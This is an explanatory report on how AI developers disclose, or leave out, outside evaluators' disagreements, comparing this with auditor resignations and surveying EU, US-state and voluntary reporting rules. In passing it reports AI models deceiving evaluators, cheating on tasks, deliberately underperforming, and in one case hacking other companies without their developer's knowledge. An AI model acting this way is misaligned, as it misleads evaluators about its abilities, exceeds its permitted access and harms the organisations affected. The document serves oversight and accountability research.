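Investors can react strongly to an auditor's departure before they know whether the auditor's concerns were justified. When the server maker Super Micro disclosed in October 2024 that Ernst & Young had resigned during an audit, its shares fell 33 per cent in a day, according to ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*. Ernst & Young had raised concerns about transparency and financial controls in July, but the rule on departing auditors did not require Super Micro to tell investors then because the firm had not yet left.

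A special committee of Super Micro's board later found no evidence of misconduct by management or the board, but recommended new financial and legal leadership (Wollman and Ford, 2024, *Super Micro finds no evidence of fraud; will replace CFO*). Ernst & Young may have had good reason to worry about the company's controls even if nobody had acted dishonestly.

### How often companies disclose a disagreement

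Few companies report a disagreement when they change auditors. This is partly for harmless reasons, since most disputes end before the auditor leaves and many companies switch to save money. But a company can also replace an auditor before an argument becomes serious enough to report. The departing auditor also has some reason not to dispute the company's account in its letter, since doing so could put off other clients.

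A change of auditor is informative even without a reported disagreement. In *Data Points*, the PCAOB, which oversees US auditors, reports that an average of 11 per cent of companies changed auditors each year from 2005 to 2024. Among companies that had to reissue past accounts because of material errors, 29 per cent had changed auditors in the year before. If, for example, 2 per cent of all companies will soon have to reissue their accounts, the chance for a company that has just changed auditors is about 5 per cent. That is a reason to look more closely, but most companies that change auditors have no such problem.

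### What would work for AI

The departing auditor's letter would be the easiest part to copy. RSM only had to state whether Ebix had described RSM's position correctly, without proving that Ebix's accounts were wrong. An AI evaluator can do the same for a system card even when nobody agrees how to measure a model's abilities. If Anthropic had asked METR for such a letter about the Mythos 5 executive summary, METR could have accepted the words "consistent with this conclusion" and added that its tests could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

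It is less clear when an AI developer should have to ask for the letter. A listed company needs an auditor every year, so outsiders notice when one leaves, but AI developers choose evaluators model by model, so an evaluator can leave unnoticed. A list like the EU's list of preliminary ratings would help, particularly if it included each evaluator's finding as well as its name.

Auditors also have powers that AI evaluators lack. US law requires listed companies to publish accounts audited by a registered firm, so when RSM resigned, Ebix could not complete its annual report until it found another auditor. Anthropic, however, could release a model without METR's agreement. A letter from METR would inform readers but put less pressure on the company to settle a dispute before publication.

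The auditors' system depends on legal liability, but liability could discourage AI evaluators. A company that misleads investors about its auditor risks penalties and lawsuits, and an auditor can be liable for a careless opinion. In 2010, Congress repealed an exemption that had protected rating agencies from liability as experts when issuers quoted their ratings in offering documents. The agencies then refused to let issuers quote them, and the SEC had to allow sales of asset-backed securities to go ahead without the ratings in those documents. A small nonprofit that faced similar liability for its opinion of an AI model might also refuse to let developers quote it.

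The biggest difference between audits and AI evaluations is that accountants have settled standards. RSM could argue that the $30 million did not meet the definition of cash, but METR and Anthropic had no comparable definition of a doubling in the pace of research. An "unqualified opinion" on an AI model would therefore suggest more certainty than any evaluator can offer. A disclaimer needs no such standard, so an evaluator who had too little time or access can already say so, and the developer can publish that statement.

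## What AI laws and reporting standards require

US law requires a listed company to publish its departing auditor's letter, but AI evaluators have no comparable right. The EU and California require large developers to report some information about outside testing, and New York soon will, but none of them requires a developer to tell the public if its evaluator disagreed. Their rules differ in how much the developer must report and who can read it.

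### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them, but companies can also show compliance by other means, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview lists 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The code's safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only the most advanced models. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

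The chapter requires a company to get outside testing unless the new model is at least about as safe as one it has already assessed, or the company looked early for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint one. In the second case, the company has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The chapter gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests, twice as long as METR had with Claude Opus 5.5.

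Evaluators must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and must reach their conclusions free from its control. Whether a fee from the company creates financial dependence probably depends on how much of the evaluator's income it provides.

The company reports to the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises these models. In its Model Report, the company must include all test results relevant to the risks, explain why it chose its evaluator, and describe the access it gave them. It must also include "any available reports" from evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. Evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. The company includes their reports "without implicit endorsement", so it can attach a critical one without conceding that the criticism is right.

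However, a company may have no report to attach if the evaluator raised its objections in a meeting or in a letter covered by a non-disclosure agreement.

The chapter requires the company to explain its decision to proceed, including "whether and how input from independent external evaluators" informed it, but does not directly require the company to say whether the evaluator agreed. A company that overruled its evaluator could probably write that it had weighed the evaluator's input alongside its own tests. An official who wanted to know what the input was would have to ask.

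The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, but it might not get the full report before the model's release. A company acting in good faith can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim version. That version must give the reasons for proceeding but need not include the external evaluators' reports, so people could be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office learns what the evaluators wrote about it.

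The public may learn even less. A company has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. The summary must describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but it doesn't have to mention the evaluators.

Evaluators who test a model after its release have stronger rights. The company must give an adequate number of them free access, including to the model's chain of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against them for publishing if they follow rules such as not misusing confidential user data. It also can't "delay or block publication for more than 30 business days" except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

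That is a much weaker power than the veto Anthropic held over METR's review in October 2026. The 30-day limit might not have helped METR, though, because it protects people who test a released model, and METR was reviewing a written argument. A published criticism can still have consequences under the code, because a company has to update its Model Report if new developments suggest that its risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

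### California and New York

California's SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). By the time such a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, "the results of those assessments" and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It can put this in its system card.

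The last item concerns the evaluators' involvement, not their findings. A sentence such as "METR tested the model for ten business days" would seem to satisfy it. The developer has to summarise an external evaluator's results only if the test was carried out under the safety framework that the developer itself writes.

SB 53 also bans any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This ban might apply to a developer that claimed its evaluator agreed when the evaluator had called the evidence inadequate. It is much less likely to apply to a developer that never mentions the evaluator's opinion. A cautious company lawyer would therefore have a reason to delete a doubtful sentence about an evaluator, even though adding the missing reservation would serve readers better.

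Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction and keep the full text for five years. For models that a company uses only internally, the developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries under the state's public records law.

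New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The lawyers Pozza, Scott and White list what developers will have to publish, and the item on outsiders again covers only the extent of their involvement. In November the state's attorney general announced an AI unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

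New York could still go further than California, because the act gives the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules. The regulator might define what a developer must report about its evaluators, though a developer could challenge a rule that added much to the act's requirements.

Legislators in both states considered requiring third-party audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final New York law omits the audits in earlier drafts. In California, the 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required third-party audits of developers, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The governor vetoed the bill. Illinois has since enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the New York and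 California laws.

The EU's AI Office may receive an evaluator's full report without the public ever seeing it. In California, developers must publish information about their evaluators, but this may be only one sentence.

### The White House accord and Congress

Federal policy so far relies on promises. In the White House accord of autumn 2026, AI companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but working with them does not ensure that the public learns what they found.

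Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026, although members had proposed several. One option is to copy California's SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposes this, partly because SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to verify a developer's claims. The group fears that without such verification, the state would enforce the law only in egregious cases. An official who reads only the developer's account will struggle to spot a subtle misstatement, and an evaluator's objection is one of the few things that could reveal it.

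### STREAM and the three reports of 2025

Voluntary standards go into far more technical detail than the laws. STREAM, the proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, is a checklist of 28 items. The last item is "Does the report describe any notable disagreements over results interpretation?" None of the three laws addresses disagreement so directly.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM standard, which came out after the reports did. For most tests, two of the researchers scored each item separately, and then all three discussed the differences and occasionally voted. They also sent the scores to the companies for comment.

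Of the 23 criteria in their summary, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. Individual reports did much worse. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any one test, and the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19.

Reed and colleagues noted that no report contained an example test question, a full account of how the company had tried to draw out the model's abilities, or a statement of what results would have changed its conclusion. If a developer never says what score would have worried it, an evaluator who gets a higher score than the developer did can't show that the developer's own reasoning now supports the opposite conclusion.

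One of their examples shows how a test's format can hide a difference of this kind. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59 per cent on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, using an easier format in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio later ran the test in its recommended format, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35. These results showed a clear improvement where OpenAI's had suggested none. Neither set of figures was wrong, but a reader of the card saw only OpenAI's. SecureBio published its recommended format after the o3 report came out, so a rule that applied only on release day would not have helped.

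STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, not attempts to break a model's safeguards or trials of how much a model helps people. Apollo's advice against deploying Claude Opus 4 concerned deception, and METR's doubts concerned a doubling in the speed of research, so a developer could follow STREAM fully and report neither.

### Comparing scores automatically

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects published scores from many sources, records whether the developer or someone else reported each one, and flags cases where the scores diverge, so readers don't have to rely on the developer to mention a conflicting result. The database holds about 102,000 results for 5,816 models.

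For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark in the database, only one party had reported a result, so a second party had rarely checked the score. Where several organisations had reported comparable results, the scores differed by more than a 5 per cent threshold in 51.9 per cent of cases. Some of those gaps will come from different test settings, which is why the cards also flag settings, but reports often omit them. When Reuel and colleagues compared paired reports by developers and outsiders, the developers had filled in none of the basic fields needed to reproduce a result, and the outsiders had filled in 16.6 per cent.

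Comparing scores can reveal only disagreements over measurement. It would not show, for example, that METR accepted many of the facts in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report but found the evidence inadequate. Audit cards, a format proposed in 2025, cover more of the context, such as who did an evaluation and what access they had, but Reuel and colleagues classify them as only a partial reporting framework.

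### Standards for evaluators

Other proposals concern the evaluators' work more than the developer's card. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels based on how much confidence an audit can support. Audits today reach at most the lowest level, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more internal information and look at the company as a whole. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

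Printing a level beside an auditor's opinion would help readers interpret it. "We found no problem" is weak evidence when the auditor had to trust the company's description of its tests, as METR's reviewers did in October. Brundage and colleagues also want audit reports to follow a standard structure that includes the auditor's conclusions and reasoning. Companies could correct factual errors but could not unduly influence the conclusions. These rules would keep a disagreement in the full report, which goes to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. The public might get only a summary or a redacted version, which could still omit the disagreement.

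Industry guidance has a larger gap. The Frontier Model Forum expects outside reviewers to identify cases where a company's conclusions "extend beyond what the data supports", but its report sets out no step for telling the public about these disagreements over evidence. The Forum says the report describes what member companies do or consider doing, "rather than prescribed standards", and lists standardising reporting among the areas that need more work.

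OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is more specific about what evaluators should write. An evaluator should state what claim its test can support, describe the system it tested and the budget it used, and explain how it checked for cheating, refusals and deliberate underperformance. The playbook cites METR's work on GPT-5.4, which estimated a time horizon of roughly 13 hours when successes that came from cheating were counted and about 6 hours when they were not. Readers who see both figures can judge how much the estimate depends on that choice. But the list does not include whether the evaluator agrees with the developer, and the playbook does not commit OpenAI to publishing an evaluator's reservations in its own cards.

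The terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 would protect an embedded evaluator who wants to make a disagreement public. The company could still leave the disagreement out of its own model card.

### Could a developer comply and leave the objection out?

Suppose a developer concludes that its model poses little biological risk because the model failed a virology exam. It hires an evaluator, which spends four weeks with the model and reproduces the exam score. The evaluator then writes to the company that the exam is too weak a test of laboratory work to support the conclusion. A non-disclosure agreement covers the letter, and the evaluator publishes nothing. The developer writes in its system card that "an independent organisation tested the model for biological risk for four weeks before release."

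The developer appears to have complied with California law, because that sentence accurately states the extent of the evaluator's involvement and the developer has summarised its own assessment and result. The same sentence would probably be enough in New York from January.

The EU code makes the omission harder because the AI Office would learn who the evaluator was and could ask for its opinion. But the evaluator's score matches the developer's, so the test results show no dispute, and the non-disclosure agreement may keep the letter out of the Model Report.

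The last column of the table applies this case to each instrument.

| Instrument | Must the developer report outside testing? | Must it report the findings? | Must it report disagreement? | Who sees it? | Could it comply and omit the objection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes; testing itself is compulsory for signatories, with two exceptions | Yes: relevant results and any available reports | Not directly; only how the evaluator's input informed the decision | The AI Office in full; the public sees a summary at most | Probably, if the letter is confidential |
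| SB 53 | Yes, its extent | Only if the test was part of the developer's own assessments | No | The public | Yes |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, its extent | Only within summaries of risk assessments | No | The public | Yes, unless new rules change this |
| STREAM (voluntary) | No separate item | Yes, for chemical and biological benchmarks | Yes, if notable | Readers of the model report | No, if the objection counts as notable |
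| Evaluation Cards (voluntary) | No; the database records who reported each score | Published scores only | Only gaps between scores | The public | Yes |
| Assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues (proposal) | The auditor reports | Yes, in the audit report | Through the auditor's conclusions | The board and some regulators in full; the public perhaps a summary | Not in the full report; possibly in the public version |
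| Frontier Model Forum's report | No | No | No | No set audience | Yes |
| OpenAI's playbook | The evaluator reports | Yes, in the evaluator's report | No | Readers of that report | Yes |

Of these, only STREAM would require the developer's own report to mention the objection. However, the developer decides what is notable and can skip the item without penalty.

### Whether disclosure should be a duty

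The best reason to keep these rules voluntary is that outside testing is largely voluntary in the United States. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to hire an evaluator. If a developer had to publish every objection its evaluator raised, it could avoid embarrassment by hiring no evaluator, choosing an agreeable one, or asking only for a narrow test. The public would then know less than it does now. An evaluator that wanted to keep its access might also make informal suggestions instead of formal objections.

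Another reason is that nobody has settled how to count a model's cheating or what doubles the pace of research, so a legal form based on today's tests would soon be outdated. The chairs of the EU code recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, but that may be too slow given how often new models are released.

The argument for requiring developers to publish evaluators' objections is that voluntary disclosure will tend to reveal mild disagreements rather than serious ones, because developers have the most to lose by publishing serious objections. A developer that discloses an objection can also look worse than rivals that stay silent, as the news coverage of Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 showed. If every developer had to publish such advice, none would look worse merely for being open.

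Voluntary forms also have a poor record. Reuel and colleagues observe that developers and evaluators have not widely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it made a similar finding about safety reporting in general: "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

The case for a narrow disclosure duty seems stronger than the case against it. The unsettled science is a good reason not to prescribe tests by law, but a developer can report what its evaluator wrote without an agreed measure of risk. A more serious objection is that a disclosure duty could lead developers to avoid outside evaluators unless they are also required to use them. The EU code offers one answer, since its signatories must use an outside evaluator if they can find a qualified one.

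A large developer in California could also make a binding promise now to print its evaluators' material objections. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties, and to comply with it. If the framework included this promise, breaking it could bring a civil penalty. The developer could later drop the promise, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

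## What companies and policymakers do with outside findings

A published finding makes a model safer only if someone acts on it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, Casper, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such action. They collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

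The researchers classed 211 of the findings as adverse. To count as adverse, a finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. The last condition makes it harder for a company to object that the researchers judged it by someone else's standards.

Casper and colleagues then searched for a company response to each of 179 findings that met preset criteria for significant risk. They counted a response only if it was proportionate and the company had publicly described a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86.0 per cent).

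The definition is strict and does not count a corrected report as a mitigation. In 2025, for example, METR's questions led Anthropic to look again at how it had trained Claude Opus 4 and to revise parts of its pilot risk report. Anthropic's repairs to Opus 4 after Apollo's warning are harder to classify, because the company described them directly below the warning but also said that its own staff had seen much the same behaviour.

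The study concludes only that there is "limited public evidence" that developers consistently respond in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. It does not show that companies ignored 86 per cent of the findings.

### Do companies act without saying so?

A company may fix a problem and never mention it. Describing the fix can show attackers where the weakness was, and crediting an outsider may suggest that the company's own tests missed something. The company may also have found the problem first, or fixed it in the next model rather than the one the evaluator tested. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, reports that it probably underestimates what they do because it relies on public documents.

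If companies acted properly on half of the 179 findings, they must have done so silently in 65 of the 154 cases without a documented response, or 42 per cent. That seems quite possible. If they acted properly on 90 per cent of the findings, they must have done so silently in 136 of those cases, or 88 per cent, which is much harder to believe of companies that also publish long documents about their safety work.

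The sample may also be unfair to developers. If a company fixes a problem while an evaluator is still writing, the finding may never be published. METR, for example, dropped some criticisms from its first review of Anthropic because the company had dealt with them. Findings from August 2026 were only about three months old when the study appeared. On the other hand, the study could not include findings that a developer had blocked, and a developer is unlikely to publicize its response to those.

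*Unmitigated?* suggests that interviews with companies could help settle the question. Incident reports and enforcement actions could also help. Repeating the original tests on later models would be more convincing than asking the companies. If weaknesses tended to disappear soon after an evaluator reported them, while similar unreported weaknesses remained, the likely explanation would be that companies had acted on the reports without saying so.

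Silent repairs may be common, but nobody outside the company can check whether they worked. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that a company send a record of what it did and why to the verifier and to the body that supervises the verifier. The verifier would then retest the system, including for new faults the repair might have caused. Anthropic's repairs to Opus 4 had no such check, since Apollo did not repeat its tests on the final model.

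*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers publicly state which of an evaluator's recommendations they will adopt, who is responsible for each and when the work should be finished, and then publish progress updates. OpenAI did part of this for gpt-oss by recording which of its reviewers' recommendations it had accepted and which it had rejected.

System cards cite few enough outside evaluations to make such replies practical. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68 per cent were internal, which leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or roughly two per card. The same few evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and developers fund some of these evaluators. The count excludes evaluations that no card cites, so a developer would have somewhat more to answer than these figures suggest.

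### What policymakers did

In the Belfer Center study, policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19 per cent) and took binding action in only one case. Unreported action is less likely to explain the low figure here, because governments normally publish laws and formal orders, although a security agency might act in private.

Many policymakers had no power to do more. The EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026, the month the study's sample ended, and the US Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. The single binding case is therefore weak evidence of whether officials took the findings seriously. But it does mean that a developer who disregarded an outside finding during those three years had little to fear from a regulator.

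Politicians without binding powers mostly write letters. In August 2026, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) wrote to ask Anthropic about three incidents in which its models had hacked other companies without Anthropic's knowledge, and complained that Anthropic had not released the relevant logs. Anthropic's reply did not address whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, so the office asked again in a follow-up letter. It also asked whether Anthropic would hold back training runs or deployments until METR had finished reviewing the incidents, which no law required Anthropic to do.

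### The UK committee's request for METR's full report

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had been questioning AI companies for weeks before it asked for METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic. In September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. The committee then announced a hearing for 13 October (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). One of the planned questions was whether companies should decide for themselves if their models need independent testing.

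The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, he asked for the unredacted report, or some other form of access to the missing material, and for the basis for each redaction. He gave the company a week.

On 4 December, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the omitted material. She wrote that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. She gave this reason for the redactions as a whole and did not explain them individually. She called the resulting difficulty of checking METR's work "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

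White's letter doesn't mention confidential disclosure, which Byrne raised the same day. Byrne (2026) accepted the case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of print, but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a committee doing essential scrutiny. He pointed out that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and had called them serious. He also thought Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He asked for the full report, in confidence, by 11 December.

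Byrne has the better argument on this point, because other developers could learn from a published report but not from one that stayed with the committee. The report could still leak, or an MP could reveal its contents in the House under the protection of parliamentary privilege. Anthropic did not raise these risks, and it could reduce them by letting members and a technical adviser read the report in a supervised room. The committee's position is weaker in practice, since Commons committees can formally order documents but have few effective ways to punish a refusal.

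Even with access to the redacted evidence, the committee's MPs would need scientists to help them interpret it, because METR found that much of it could plausibly be read in several ways. An explanation of each redaction would have been easier for Anthropic to give and for MPs to use, since it could show which redactions protected training methods and which hid only overall figures. But Byrne's second letter does not repeat the request for these explanations.

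*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes settling such questions before a dispute begins. The company and the supervising body would receive the full record, including confidential material. A panel resolving a particular dispute would see the parts relevant to its case. A business using the model would see how the model performs in that business's setting, but none of the developer's trade secrets. A parliamentary committee fits none of these categories, so someone would have to decide in advance which level of access it should have.

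### How people read "likely" and "unlikely"

Until they see the evidence, Byrne's committee and most other readers have to rely on an evaluator's choice of words. Psychologists have studied how people interpret words for probability in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90 per cent, "unlikely" as at most 33 per cent, and "very unlikely" as at most 10 per cent.

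For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues asked more than 10,000 people in 24 countries what probabilities they thought sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. People's answers were closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended: they took "very likely" as less certain and "very unlikely" as more probable. Printing the numerical range next to the words brought their answers closer to the intended meaning. In an earlier US experiment, reported in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2012), Budescu, Por and Broomell found that interpretations also varied with people's ideology and their views on climate change, but that the numbers helped regardless of those views.

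Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating environmental risks*, found that people also attach a higher probability to the same phrase when it describes a more severe event. Both effects could lead readers to overestimate the risk when an AI developer calls a catastrophe "very unlikely". For example, the developer might mean 1 per cent while the reader understands 15 per cent.

News reports can have the opposite effect by removing the hedges. METR limited its finding to well-specified tasks, on which it thought Anthropic's models were "likely" getting better about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On the day of publication, an Associated Press story published by Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), summarised this as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". The summary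 dropped "likely" and the restriction to well-specified tasks, and changed the period of comparison. Anthropic's letter to the committee kept all three.

Numbers would help readers of AI evaluations, although an evaluator with no sound method could give a false impression of precision. The IPCC partly addresses this problem with two scales, one for how probable an outcome is and one for how confident the authors are, given the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. A single phrase such as "low risk" can't convey METR's verdict on Anthropic's February risk report, because METR thought a catastrophe very improbable but had little confidence in the evidence Anthropic had published.

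### What reported disagreement does to trust

Reporting uncertainty as a range around a number seems likely to reduce readers' trust in a system card less than developers may fear. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, mostly when the researchers described the uncertainty in words instead of giving a range.

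Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, found that reports of experts disagreeing usually had negative effects on audiences, such as making the science seem less credible. Error ranges and probabilities usually had positive effects or none. A developer that publishes "our estimate is 20 per cent and METR's is 35" might therefore lose more trust than one that publishes "between 20 and 35 per cent", even though the first is more informative.

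The layout of a disagreement can also mislead readers. For *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?* (2016), Koehler showed people how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various claims. Participants who also read a comment from one economist on each side were worse at telling near-consensus from a real split, even though they saw the same counts. A card that prints an evaluator's objection beside the developer's reply could similarly lead readers to imagine two opposed camps when, as in METR's reviews of Anthropic, both sides agreed that the risk was low.

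None of these experiments involved AI evaluations, and officials who read technical reports for a living may do better than the public. The experiments also measured whether trust fell, not whether it fell by the right amount. If an evaluator has good reason to think a company's evidence is weak, readers ought to trust that evidence less.

### Publishing evidence as well as verdicts

Cotra argues for publishing the evidence behind an evaluator's verdict, so that readers can judge some of it themselves or ask someone who can, instead of having to decide whom to trust. OpenAI describes outside evaluations as a source of "additional evidence for claims" about a model's abilities and safeguards. Cotra thinks checking companies' claims is useful but premature, because the claims are vague and leave out important questions. She wants evaluators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about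 the risk and finding creative ways to test them.

Her larger aim is technical standards for the whole industry. Companies and outside scientists can't agree on standards until they know what each company does now and how well it works. Publication would also involve scientists who could be harmed by a loss of control over AI but gain much less than company employees from faster development. She expects these scientists to strike a different balance between safety and speed.

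Cotra accepts that readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but other researchers would be able to help resolve a disagreement between METR and Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues put more weight on trusted auditors, who would see confidential details and publish conclusions that others could rely on. Their approach suits readers such as MPs and insurers, who couldn't interpret the raw evidence. But it works best when auditors agree on methods, and METR's estimates of the pace of progress varied widely with the method.

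Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to make evaluation results useful now that companies have promised evaluators access. METR's work at Anthropic shows why access alone is not enough, since the public never saw most of METR's best evidence. A model card that reports little besides how long an evaluator spent with the model also leaves the public without the evidence.

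Outsiders can learn some facts only if a company chooses to disclose them. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with reporting that their research models had broken into other organisations' systems. He adds that nobody outside those labs could have discovered, reproduced or verified the incidents.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators publish more detailed reports at least quarterly, but acknowledges that these take longer to prepare and review and are more likely to expose vulnerabilities or trade secrets. The confidential disclosure Byrne requested would avoid most of the risk of exposure and let MPs and their advisers judge METR's reasoning. However, other developers could not learn from the evidence, and scientists outside the committee could not challenge it.

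## A minimum statement of disagreement, tested on the cases

Most readers will never see an evaluator's full evidence, whether the developer publishes it or shows it to MPs in confidence. They will see a few lines about it, which developers and evaluators have no agreed way of writing. As a result, readers learned very different things from the main cases of 2025 and 2026.

| Case | Kind of disagreement | Who wrote the public wording | What readers did not get | Did the developer reply? | Did anything change? |
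|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo on Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Decision | Apollo, quoted in Anthropic's card | Apollo's tests on the released version | Yes, in detail | Anthropic repaired the model before release |
| METR on Anthropic's pilot risk report (October 2025) | Evidence | METR | The issues METR dropped from its draft | Only in general terms | Anthropic revised parts of the report |
| METR on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report (May 2026) | Evidence | METR | Private evidence that METR had seen | To METR, during the review | Anthropic was due to correct its account of a survey |
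| Barrett and colleagues on Google DeepMind's safety case (2026) | Evidence | The reviewers | Basic facts about the scope of the argument | It could comment on a draft | No known change |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | No conclusion on the model's time horizon | METR, with OpenAI's approval | Unknown | Not in METR's post | No known change |
| METR on Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | No conclusion on an upper limit to its abilities | METR in the card's body, Anthropic in its summary | In the summary, the missing upper limit | Not on this point | No known change |
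| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Measurement | METR in the body, Anthropic in the summary | In the summary, the above-trend result | Not on this point | No known change |
| METR on Anthropic's July 2026 models (November 2026) | Threshold | METR | Most of METR's best evidence | Yes, in a post on X and a letter to MPs | Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |

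METR broadly accepted the developer's overall judgement in all six of its cases. A card with a single box for "agrees" or "disagrees" would have shown six agreements. Readers would not have learned that in one case METR found the evidence inadequate, and in another thought it plausible that the models had crossed a threshold.

The evaluator's hedges mostly stayed in when the evaluator wrote the text, but mostly disappeared when a developer shortened it. Only the Opus 4 card put a specific objection next to a specific answer. The changes that followed were mostly to documents, and Anthropic altered a model in just one case. No developer in the eight cases printed a statement from the evaluator on whether the developer had described the evaluator's findings fairly.

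### The proposed entry

The form below is this reference's own proposal. A developer would print one entry for each outside evaluation, on a single page beside the evaluator's findings, with a two-sentence version in the executive summary.

| Field | What goes in it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model version and dates | The version the evaluator examined, the version the developer released, and when the work took place | A finding about one version may not hold for the next. |
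| 2. Question asked | The question the evaluator set out to answer, fixed before the work began | Without it, readers can mistake a narrow test for a verdict on the whole model. |
| 3. Access given and refused | What the evaluator could use and read, for how long, and which requests the developer turned down | An evaluator can miss a problem because it lacked the access to find it. |
| 4. Evaluator's conclusion | Up to 100 words by the evaluator, including how confident it is | Hedges tend to disappear when someone else paraphrases a finding. |
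| 5. Developer's conclusion | The sentence in the card or risk report that the finding bears on | Readers can then compare the two positions directly. |
| 6. Kind and materiality of the difference | "Agree", "disagree", "cannot tell" or "not asked" for measurement, evidence, threshold, decision and overall conclusion, and why any difference matters | Two parties can agree on the overall conclusion and on little else. |
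| 7. Redactions | Whether the developer cut anything, whether the conclusion depends on it, and whether the missing evidence made the risk look higher or lower | Readers need to know how much they are taking on trust. |
| 8. Developer's reply | What the developer accepts, rejects and has changed, and whether the evaluator tested the change | A developer can believe it has fixed a problem and be wrong. |
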